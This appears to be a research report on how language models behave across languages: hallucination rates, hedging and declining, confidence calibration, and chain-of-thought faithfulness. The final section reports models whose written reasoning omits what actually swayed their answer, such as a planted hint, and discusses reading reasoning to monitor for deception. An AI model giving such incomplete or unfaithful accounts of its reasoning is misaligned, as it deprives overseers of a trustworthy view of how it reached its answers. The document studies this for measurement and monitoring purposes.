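Usually they do. When a model gets the same questions in several languages, it tends to give more false answers in the languages with less training text. The main contrary result comes from a study that used different questions for each language. The size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count as an error and how they treat "I don't know".

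### Three ways to count

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and in Thai.

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 200 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Invented tokens per answer | 16 | 8 |
| Invented tokens as a share of all tokens | 8% | 10% |
| Questions answered correctly | 60 | 30 |
| Questions answered wrongly | 30 | 25 |
| Questions declined | 10 | 45 |

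The model appears to make things up less in Thai than in English if we count invented tokens per answer, because its Thai answers are shorter, but more if we divide by length. It also gave fewer wrong answers in Thai, but only because it declined to answer so often, and it gave half as many right answers. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 30 out of 40 in English and 25 out of 70 in Thai.

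The comparison with English can reverse depending on whether a study counts errors or measures the error rate. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, asked six open models for biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. They split each biography into single facts, which another model checked against English Wikipedia. The average English biography contained 82 facts, and Wikipedia supported 72% of them. In the five languages with the least text, including Tamil and Swahili, the average was 34 facts, with 48% supported. The average biography therefore contained about 23 unsupported facts in English and about 18 in those five languages, even though the unsupported share was almost twice as high in the five languages.

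### Three results that seem to conflict

The widest survey is by Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* They took articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages, had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions that the articles could answer, and put these to 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. A detector that reads the text of an answer, not the model's activations, compared each answer with the article and flagged invented tokens. Since the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its count:

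rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

Here H is the number of flagged tokens and N is the total number of tokens. P is the share of flagged tokens that are invented, and R is the share of invented tokens that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with P at 60% and R at 75%. Then 600 of the flagged tokens are invented. Those 600 are 75% of all invented tokens, so the total is 800 and the rate is 8%.

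Averaged over the languages, the models' hallucination rates were between 7% and 12%. A language's rate did not correlate with how much text exists in it, measured in web pages or Wikipedia articles. The lowest rate was 5.8% in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and the highest was 16.8% in Hebrew. Models that officially support more languages tended to have higher rates, but this correlation is based on a handful of model families and is only just statistically significant.

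Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that models made things up more often in languages with less text. They gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in it, so the test measures whether a model sticks to its source rather than what it remembers. All five did worst in Icelandic. The smallest, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, included at least one invented token in 60% of its Icelandic answers, compared with 52% in Danish, 17% in German and 7% in English.

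*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) falls between these two. It tested 12 Llama and Gemma models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in English and in professional translations into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. It concluded that truthfulness varied less between languages than expected, which is fair for the three Romance languages but not for Basque. A judge model rated the six chat models' answers as truthful 76.5% of the time in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque.

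The other six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they made the overall gap look smaller. Their average score was lower in English (46.3%) than in Spanish (51.7%) or Galician (54.1%). In Spanish and Galician they often replied that they had no comment, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. People who checked the answers of the 70-billion-parameter base Llama 3 rated 60% truthful and 71% informative in Galician, against 36% and 98% in English.

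### What explains the disagreement?

Answer length explains little of the difference between languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers, with more invented tokens, in languages they handle well, but length had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate (−0.05). The gaps in the biographies and in Icelandic also remain after dividing by length.

Translation doesn't seem to be the cause either. Calvo Figueras and colleagues repeated their test with questions translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the chat models' average score in each language changed by no more than about one point. Machine translation might distort the results more in a language with less text available than Basque.

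The task is a better explanation for the difference between Sindhi and Hebrew. The questions in each language came from articles in that language, so the low rate in Sindhi may only mean that its questions were easier. The survey also did not measure what answers leave out, so a short, vague answer could be useless and still contain little for a detector to flag.

The form of the question can affect whether a gap between languages appears, even when the facts are the same. The nine-point gap between English and Galician in the chat models' own answers disappeared when they had to choose between ready-made TruthfulQA answers, where they scored 57.7% in English and 58.2% in Galician. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and swapped people, places or things to produce 2,000 false statements, then asked models to judge the true and false statements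 in eight languages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was slightly more accurate on the true statements in Korean (88.4%) than in German (85.4%), but on the false ones some models were up to 28 points less accurate in Korean and Japanese than in European languages.

A model that too readily answers "true" in Korean would produce this pattern, and a test made only of true statements would not reveal this bias. In most comparisons, the models were also better at rejecting plausible falsehoods than nonsensical ones, which suggests they were not simply checking each statement against what they knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 showed no such gap between European and East Asian languages, though Gemini may have had an advantage because it also wrote the statements.

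Detector quality probably matters too, and could bias the two studies in opposite directions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated P and R from errors that GPT-4 had planted in the text. The resulting rates correlated strongly (0.83) with rates based on human labels in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, but all five languages have plenty of text. If the detector misses more of the models' real errors in Sindhi than of GPT-4's planted ones, the true rate is higher than 5.8%. Thoresen and Smart are concerned that their classifier may flag correct answers more often in languages like Icelandic, which would make their rates too high. Both possibilities are worth taking seriously, because *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a range of models identify hallucinations in four languages, and they did best in English and worst in Hindi.

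Thoresen and Smart also point out that Icelandic words break into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag one by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of tokens, a 10-token answer has about a 10% chance of at least one flag and a 20-token answer about 18%. But stray flags would make the share of affected answers much larger than the share of affected tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter model both were 18% in Icelandic, so the classifier was mostly rejecting whole answers.

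Human ratings avoid the detector's problem and also show a gap. On the same 100 TruthfulQA questions, people rated 67% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's answers as truthful in English and 34% in Basque. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the figures were 73% and 62%.

### Facts that models don't know in Arabic or English

To avoid making things up, a model has to decline when it doesn't know the answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested what five open models know, using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Another model wrote a question about each fact in Arabic and, separately, in English, and each of the five models answered both questions eight times. A fact counts as known if at least 75% of the answers are right, unknown if fewer than 25% are, and weak otherwise.

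Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. The models did somewhat worse in Arabic than in English, even though the facts concern Arab culture. On a sample of about 150,000 facts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B was right 21.6% of the time and wrong 75.9% in Arabic, compared with 31.2% and 66.9% in English. Some of this gap may come from the automatic marking, which missed a fair number of right answers. The gap still counts against one explanation of the Sindhi result, that questions drawn from a language's own Wikipedia favour that language.

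The title refers to how much the models have in common. Aijaz and colleagues took pairs of models from different families and divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. In Arabic and English, this overlap was between 0.75 and 0.91. For known facts, it was between 0.16 and 0.61.

Chance alone would produce much of that contrast. Suppose two models each don't know 80 facts out of 100, chosen at random. On average, 64 facts will be unknown to both models and 96 to at least one, an overlap of 0.67. Both will know 4 facts and at least one will know 36, an overlap of 0.11. Aijaz and colleagues compared the real models' overlap in Arabic with chance and found that, by this measure, the models shared more of what they knew than of what they didn't. The overlap in what they knew was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce, while the overlap in what they didn't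 know was 1.1 to 1.6 times.

When one model lacks a fact, another model lacks it too in 76 to 99% of cases. A national developer could therefore use a list of facts that another model lacks as a first guess at what its own model will get wrong. But this guess is only 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that its model lacks every fact.

### Does more hedging mean more honesty?

All five models hedged, answering "I don't know" or something similar, more often in Arabic than in English. The table gives the share of unknown facts on which each model hedged.

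| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

These figures overstate how often a user would see a hedge, because a fact counts if even one of the eight answers hedges. For Llama in Arabic, the share of individual answers that hedge could be from about 6%, if the model hedges in one of the eight answers for each counted fact, to 51.5%, if it hedges in all eight. In English the range is 0.6% to 5%. These ranges don't overlap, so Llama hedges more in Arabic than in English. For Qwen and gpt-oss the ranges do overlap, so the difference between languages could be much smaller than in the table.

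Hedging more makes a model more honest only if it hedges on what it doesn't know and answers what it does know. The table covers only unknown facts, so it can't show whether a model does both.

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated 313 solvable maths problems into French and Greek, along with 1,102 versions that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. They tested six models, including Krikri, the Greek adaptation of Llama 3.1. When the prompt allowed it to call a problem unsolvable, Krikri declined more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, but it also declined more of the solvable ones. A French adaptation of Llama behaved the same way in French. Adaptation seems to have made both models more likely to decline problems in the target language, without making them much better at telling solvable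 problems from unsolvable ones.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also compared each verdict with a probe for whether the problem is solvable. The comparison doesn't clearly show greater honesty in Greek. With that prompt, Krikri's verdicts on unsolvable problems agreed with the probe 56% of the time in Greek and 41% in English, but over all problems and both prompts, the figures were 51% and 50%.

Two results count in favour of the extra hedging. Krikri solved only 14.7% of the solvable problems in Greek when told simply to solve them, so it would probably have failed many of the solvable problems it declined. Declining those was reasonable, even though the test counts it as an error. With the plain prompt, both Qwen3 models declined more unsolvable problems and fewer solvable ones in Greek than in English, which is the pattern an honest model should show.

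Decisions about when to decline are otherwise often worse in languages with less text. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, scored a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withdrew a wrong one. With their best method, GPT-4o's decisions on translated exam questions were correct 83% of the time in Italian but only 66 to 68% in Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. Llama's extra caution in Arabic is therefore weak evidence that its Arabic answers deserve more trust. (Whether a model's stated confidence is reliable in each language is a related but separate question.)

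### Do larger and newer models close the gap?

Small models do worst outside English. The table, ordered by model size, shows the share of answers in Thoresen and Smart's test that contained at least one invented token.

| Model | English | Icelandic | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 60% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 27% | 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 26% | 24 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 18% | 17 |
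| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 19% | 16 |

The gap between the Icelandic and English rates of invented answers shrinks by more than two-thirds from the smallest model to the largest, but the ratio does not fall steadily. The Icelandic rate is about nine times the English rate in the smallest model, higher still in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and about six times in the largest. Icelandic speakers gain a lot from a larger model but are still several times as likely as English speakers to get an invented answer.

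In the 30-language survey, too, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had lower hallucination rates overall than those with 1.7 to 3 billion, and the difference was greater among models that support many languages. However, the larger Gemma 2 had a higher rate than the smaller one. On TruthfulQA, larger models did better in every language, but the gap between languages did not reliably narrow. The gap between English and Basque fell from 15 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 11 in the 27-billion version, but rose from 19 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 24 in the 70-billion version.

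Larger models may not close the gap between English and other languages, because a model can learn a fact in English and still be unable to use it in another language. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, fine-tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on English questions and answers about Singaporean culture, then tested them in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts judged whether each answer was complete and free of errors. In Tamil, only 1% of Gemma's answers and 2% of Llama's passed. When the researchers trained the models to work out an answer in English before replying in Tamil, 38% and 43% passed. So the models had learned many of the facts but could not recall them directly from a Tamil question. A larger model and more training data did not close the gap, as 85% of answers passed in English and 24% in low-resource languages.

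Evidence on frontier models is thinner. *HalluScore* (2026) used Arabic questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, and found factual errors in 25% of GPT-5's answers and 33% of Claude Opus's. Without results for the same questions in English, we can't tell how many of these errors are due to Arabic. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most errors on two common kinds of multilingual test came from wrong facts or faulty reasoning, not from misunderstanding the language. Some of GPT-5's errors would therefore probably appear in English too. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

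Newer models also rarely refuse to answer. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages and counted replies that refused and gave no useful information. The older GPT-4o refused about 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These models will therefore almost always answer a medical question in Zulu, even if they don't know the answer.

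## Is a model's confidence as reliable outside English?

Outside English, most models' confidence matches their accuracy less closely and is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling confidence using a few hundred labelled examples in the language can bring it closer to accuracy, but this can't help a model that is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong.

### How to measure it

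Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 16 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 90%, as it should be. In the second it is 40%, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 60/100 × |90% − 90%| + 40/100 × |40% − 60%| = 8%

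Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers first sort the answers into, say, 10 equal ranges of confidence.

AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Of the 70 right answers, 54 are in the 90% group, and of the 30 wrong answers, 24 are in the 60% group. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 54/70 × 24/30 = 62% of pairs. Another 34% are ties, so the AUROC is 79%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, subtracting 30 points from every confidence score would leave it at 79% but raise the ECE to 22%.

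### Eight model families

The widest comparison, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight families of open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of four-option questions translated by people. MMMLU consists of exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The table shows the MMMLU results.

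| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
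| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

AUROC is higher in English for all eight models. ECE is lower in English for all but Olmo3, which is badly calibrated in every language. Qwen3's ECE gap is only 1.6 points, which Zhou and colleagues link to its training on 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. The two generations differ in other ways too, so the link is only suggestive. Qwen3's 95% confidence intervals for English and the other languages overlap, so the gap could be due to chance.

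The size of the gap depends on the test. On Belebele, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.0% in English and averaged 10.9% across all the languages, a much smaller difference than on MMMLU. When LLaMA3 wrote its own answers to trivia and maths questions, its ECE was about twice as high outside English.

Some MMMLU questions are also faulty. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked a sample of 144 in six languages and found major defects in 38, mostly answer options that no longer matched the original. Such defects lower accuracy, so they would make an overconfident model look worse calibrated than it is.

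### When ECE misleads

ECE means little without accuracy and AUROC beside it. LLaMA3's second-lowest ECE on MMMLU, after English, was 8.2% in Yoruba, but the model was close to guessing in that language. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its average confidence was also low, at 29.4%. With an AUROC of only 58%, its confidence barely helped a user tell correct answers from wrong ones. On Belebele, the model's ECE was lower in Lao (2.1%) than in English, though its accuracy was 32.5% in Lao and 87.8% in English.

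The Chinese result has a different problem, because the reported ECE of 41.9% is higher than the other figures allow. LLaMA3 answered 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, with an average confidence of 22.2% when it was right and 23.6% when it was wrong. ECE would be highest if every answer formed its own group, because then no gaps could cancel out. The average gap would be 77.8 points for right answers and 23.6 for wrong ones:

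0.231 × 77.8% + 0.769 × 23.6% = 36.1%

Putting answers into larger groups can only lower this figure. Zhou and colleagues noticed that Chinese had a poor ECE but a good Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They attribute the disagreement to accuracy below chance, and advise against interpreting calibration in such cases. The advice is sensible, but below-chance accuracy doesn't explain an ECE above the maximum. The Brier score of 19.6% is compatible with the averages above, so the mistake is probably in the ECE. Leaving out Chinese lowers the average for the other languages only to about 22%, so the main finding still holds.

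### Better confidence before the last layer

Zhou and colleagues report that LLaMA3 is well calibrated in English but underconfident on average in other languages, with 34.5% confidence and 41.2% accuracy. Aya, a model built for many languages, is overconfident in all of them, including English. The proposed explanation is that LLaMA3's later training concentrated on English, while Aya's developers focused more on covering many languages than on calibration. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models in both ways.

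To find where calibration worsens, the researchers converted each layer's activations into probabilities, as the logit lens does, and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. In English, expected calibration error fell steadily and was lowest at the last layer. In most other languages, it was lowest in the late-middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then rose again. This fits the three-phase account. If mostly English training has tuned the last layers to English, an earlier layer could give a better confidence estimate in Hindi. The pattern also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

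The repair takes confidence from earlier layers but keeps the model's final answer. The simplest version uses the single layer with the lowest average ECE across languages. Another averages the probabilities from all layers that are better calibrated than the final layer. The most elaborate version, LACE, chooses those layers separately for each language. The researchers also tried recalibration, which fits a rising curve that maps each confidence score to the accuracy observed at that score.

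| Source of confidence | LLaMA3's ECE | Aya's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Last layer, recalibrated | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| Average of good layers | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| Good layers for each language (LACE) | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| LACE, recalibrated | 3.1% | 3.5% |

These MMMLU results come from questions that the researchers had not used to choose the layers. But the comparison favours LACE because it had a separate recalibration curve for each language, while the last layer had one curve for all languages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from treating languages separately. The choice of layer clearly matters for LLaMA3, though, because switching to the best single layer raised its AUROC from 64% to 71%, which recalibration alone could not do. The same switch slightly lowered Aya's AUROC.

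LACE needs labelled questions in each language. The researchers used 1,000, and 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers. LACE can also make calibration worse in English. On maths questions, it cut LLaMA3's average ECE in the other languages from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. A developer could avoid this by still using the last layer for English.

### Percentages and hedges

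Users usually see a model's confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "probably", rather than as its internal probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these signals in 23 versions of open models, including the European EuroLLM, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option was best calibrated, followed by how often the model repeated an answer over ten attempts, then verbal hedges, and finally stated percentages. Averaged over all the methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language tested except French.

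The order changed when five of the models had to write an answer without seeing any options. Hedges were then better calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 49.0% compared with 53.7%, but their calibration was still very poor. In a longer answer, the average token probability depends heavily on how predictable the wording is, which has little to do with whether the answer is true.

Even a well-chosen hedge can mislead readers who interpret it differently than intended. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language to read 80 answers and mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer seemed to express. The average range was 39 to 61% in English, 47 to 69% in Italian and 34 to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than the others to phrases meant to express the least confidence, and Japanese speakers gave the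 lowest values to phrases meant to express high confidence.

These phrases were supposed to convey the same levels of confidence, but GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language, so the differences could come from the phrases as well as the readers. The researchers also excluded people whose ratings of very confident or very doubtful phrases fell outside set limits, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. This removes careless answers but could hide real disagreement. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a model's caution only by how often it hedges, as in the comparison of Arabic and English answers to unknown questions.

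Researchers can also show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability the model assigns to "True" as its confidence. The question, the answer and the instruction to check it can each be in a different language. Yeom and colleagues varied all three in ten models and six languages. Changing only the language of the checking instruction shifted ECE by up to 4 points. AUROC improved on two of three tests when the answer was in the same language as the question or the checking instruction, but calibration did not. Two studies of "confidence in Hindi" may therefore disagree because one wrote its instructions in English.

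### Can an estimator trained in one language work in another?

Another approach is to train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in one language and tested them in five others. The table shows how probes trained on English performed on trivia questions, using activations from the end of the answer.

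| Test language | Llama's accuracy | AUROC, Llama | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Qwen3 | ECE, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 78% | 13% | 78% | 13% |
| French | 27% | 76% | 23% | 77% | 14% |
| Spanish | 24% | 74% | 20% | 79% | 25% |
| Polish | 26% | 72% | 41% | 74% | 21% |
| Russian | 17% | 74% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Japanese | 14% | 64% | 68% | 78% | 20% |

The probes still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well in most languages. Across all language pairs, ranking tended to transfer best between closely related languages. Calibration was much less predictable. Llama's English probe had an expected calibration error of 68% in Japanese, compared with about 10% for a probe trained on Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues explain that a probe also learns how often the model is right in the training language, so it is overconfident in a language where the model is right less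 often.

This can account for only part of the failure, because Llama's accuracy in Japanese was only 24 points below its accuracy in English. The automatic judge sometimes rejected right answers in Japanese, which may exaggerate that gap. This explanation also doesn't show why a Llama probe trained on French had an ECE of 54% in Spanish, although the two languages are closely related and Llama was about equally accurate in them. A developer therefore can't predict from a model's accuracy or the similarity of two languages whether a probe trained on one will be calibrated in the other.

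A probe trained in one language can still be better calibrated in another than the confidence the model states. On trivia, a probe trained on French had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16% to 24% for Qwen3 in the other five languages, compared with 59% to 72% for the model's stated percentages. As with the hallucination detectors, some information about correctness carries over, but the probe's confidence estimates need to be checked in the new language.

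### When software acts on confidence

Miscalibration matters most when a program accepts or rejects a model's answers without anyone reading them. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models built for this kind of use, such as choosing which tool to call or judging whether a message is harmful. They compared English with 13 other languages on the same items. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

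Each model's answers were accepted only above a confidence threshold, set so that 95% of its accepted English answers were right. With the same threshold, 90.6% of accepted answers were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers roughly doubled. Raising the threshold in Tamil restored 95% accuracy, but the models then answered only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English, and the rest would have to go to a person or another model.

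Setting a new threshold takes little data. Accuracy on new items averaged 93.7% with 50 labelled items in a language and 94.7% with 200. But the items need to be realistic. Du and colleagues gave the models two translations of the same questions, one by people and one by a language model, and the models were more accurate on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On Tamil reading questions, the accuracy gap with English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation. A team that sets its threshold using machine-translated questions may set it too low.

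The choice of base model also matters. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The models did not split this way in German, Spanish or Malay, so good results in those languages would not have revealed the problem.

A system can also use a model's confidence to decide which questions to send to a larger, more expensive model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, pairing models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. They pooled questions from all four languages and sent the half on which the smaller model was least confident to the larger one.

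This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading questions and 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification, compared with sending a random half. It made almost no difference on harder questions about knowledge and reasoning. The larger models could have corrected many of the small models' errors on those questions, but the small models were not noticeably less confident when they were wrong. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong.

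Pooling the questions also meant that the share sent to the larger model varied by language, by as much as 30 percentage points. If a model is more confident in one language, fewer of its questions in that language fall in the less confident half. On average, 44% of the English questions went to the larger model, compared with 51 to 53% in the other three languages, though in some settings the share was lowest for Bangla or Urdu.

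Hossen and colleagues also tried sending the least confident half of the questions in each language. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the pooled method's in seven of nine comparisons. English gained 1.4 points on average, while the other languages lost between 0.3 and 0.6. Sending the same share from each language therefore slightly widened the average accuracy gap, because the models already did best in English.

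## Does a model's written reasoning reveal as much in other languages?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another program can read it to check an answer or look for signs of deception, without access to the model's activations. This helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. In several experiments, answers depended more on the reasoning in other languages than in English, at least on some tasks. But the reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer, and many models write it in English or Chinese whatever language the user speaks.

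### Two ways to test written reasoning

Written reasoning is *faithful* if the steps it states are the ones the answer depends on. Suppose a model explains that Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital, and then answers "Canberra". If the model recalled Canberra and would have given that answer after any text, the explanation is not faithful, even though every sentence in it is true.

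One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short, replace it with filler or insert a mistake, and then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need the text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) developed this approach in English.

The other kind of test adds a hint to the question. Researchers record the model's answer, then ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a different option. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test in English on three small models, and the reasoning for at least 80% of the switched answers counted as unfaithful.

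The researchers argue that many of these failures show incomplete rather than unfaithful reasoning. In some models, more than half of the failed cases counted as faithful under tests that alter the reasoning or remove a step from the model's knowledge. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Hints hidden in the formatting or metadata still went mostly unmentioned.

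Faithfulness scores also depend on the classification method. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three methods gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring, but advise against treating it as an explanation without further checks.

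### Do answers depend more on the reasoning outside English?

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on school maths problems in 11 languages. Six were Qwen and Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its larger model R1. The researchers made each model reason in the language of the problem, changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning, and counted how often the final answer repeated the wrong number.

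| Model | English | Average of the ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46% | 45% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 53% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 49% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 37% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their written reasoning in other languages than in English, but the table supports this only for the three larger models. The smaller ones copied the wrong number about equally often in English and in other languages. The larger models probably differ because they can solve a school maths problem in English without written steps, but still need them in other languages. The two remaining models, both from the Qwen3 family, copied the wrong number only about 6% of the time, perhaps because they had seen the problems in training.

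These models also reason in English by default, so some of the difference may come from making them reason in a language they don't normally use.

To test the quality of the reasoning, the researchers inserted one language's reasoning into another language's prompt. R1-Qwen-14B solved 87% of the Telugu problems when given Chinese reasoning, but only 40% of the Chinese problems when given Telugu reasoning. Consistency, measured as the overlap between the problems solved before and after a swap, was higher for related languages such as English and German than for distant pairs such as Bengali and French. Translating Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English before inserting it usually raised accuracy, so the language of the reasoning mattered as well as its content.

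Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether models can give the right answer before it appears in their written reasoning. They stopped the reasoning at regular intervals, asked for an answer immediately, and scored the models on how well they did this. On school maths, R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The gap could mean that the model needs its written steps more in Swahili and Telugu, but it is also less accurate in those languages with complete reasoning, and the score does not adjust for that. On competition maths, no model scored above 0.06 in any language, so the models needed the written steps in every language on hard problems.

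### The reliance hypothesis

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in languages with less training text. If so, reliance should rise in those languages on knowledge questions, but not on questions that the model has to work out in any language.

In October 2026 they tested this on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Half of the eight subjects mainly require knowledge, such as world religions, and half require mathematics or logic. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers altered the reasoning in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing it all with dots, swapping one word for its opposite, and paraphrasing most of it. They then measured how much the model's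 confidence in its original answer fell:

Δ = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability of that answer with the original reasoning, and z′ is its probability with the altered reasoning. If a one-word mistake lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 90%, Δ is 0, which means the answer did not depend on that word.

On knowledge questions, the average Δ from a one-word mistake rose by 0.16 for each tenfold drop in the amount of text in a language. Yoruba has almost eight orders of magnitude less text than English, and its average Δ was 1.2 higher. Dots and paraphrases showed the same trend, but keeping the first third did not. On mathematics and logic, reliance did not rise significantly as the amount of text fell, under any of the four changes.

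Models relied on their reasoning for more answers in lower-resource languages, but they didn't rely on it more heavily for each one. The mistake made 4% of answers to knowledge questions noticeably less likely in English and 35% in Yoruba. Most of these answers stayed the same. On questions about world religions, for example, the mistake changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

Models' lower confidence in Yoruba can't explain why their reliance on the reasoning rose on only one kind of question. Any disturbance might change an unsure answer, but confidence fell by about the same amount on both kinds. Within a single language, less confident answers also depended no more on the reasoning than confident ones.

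The Yoruba evidence is limited, however. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and Aya did so for only 4% of the Yoruba questions. Accuracy on the usable Yoruba answers was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that inserted the mistakes also sometimes rewrote much more than one word, particularly in Swahili and Bengali.

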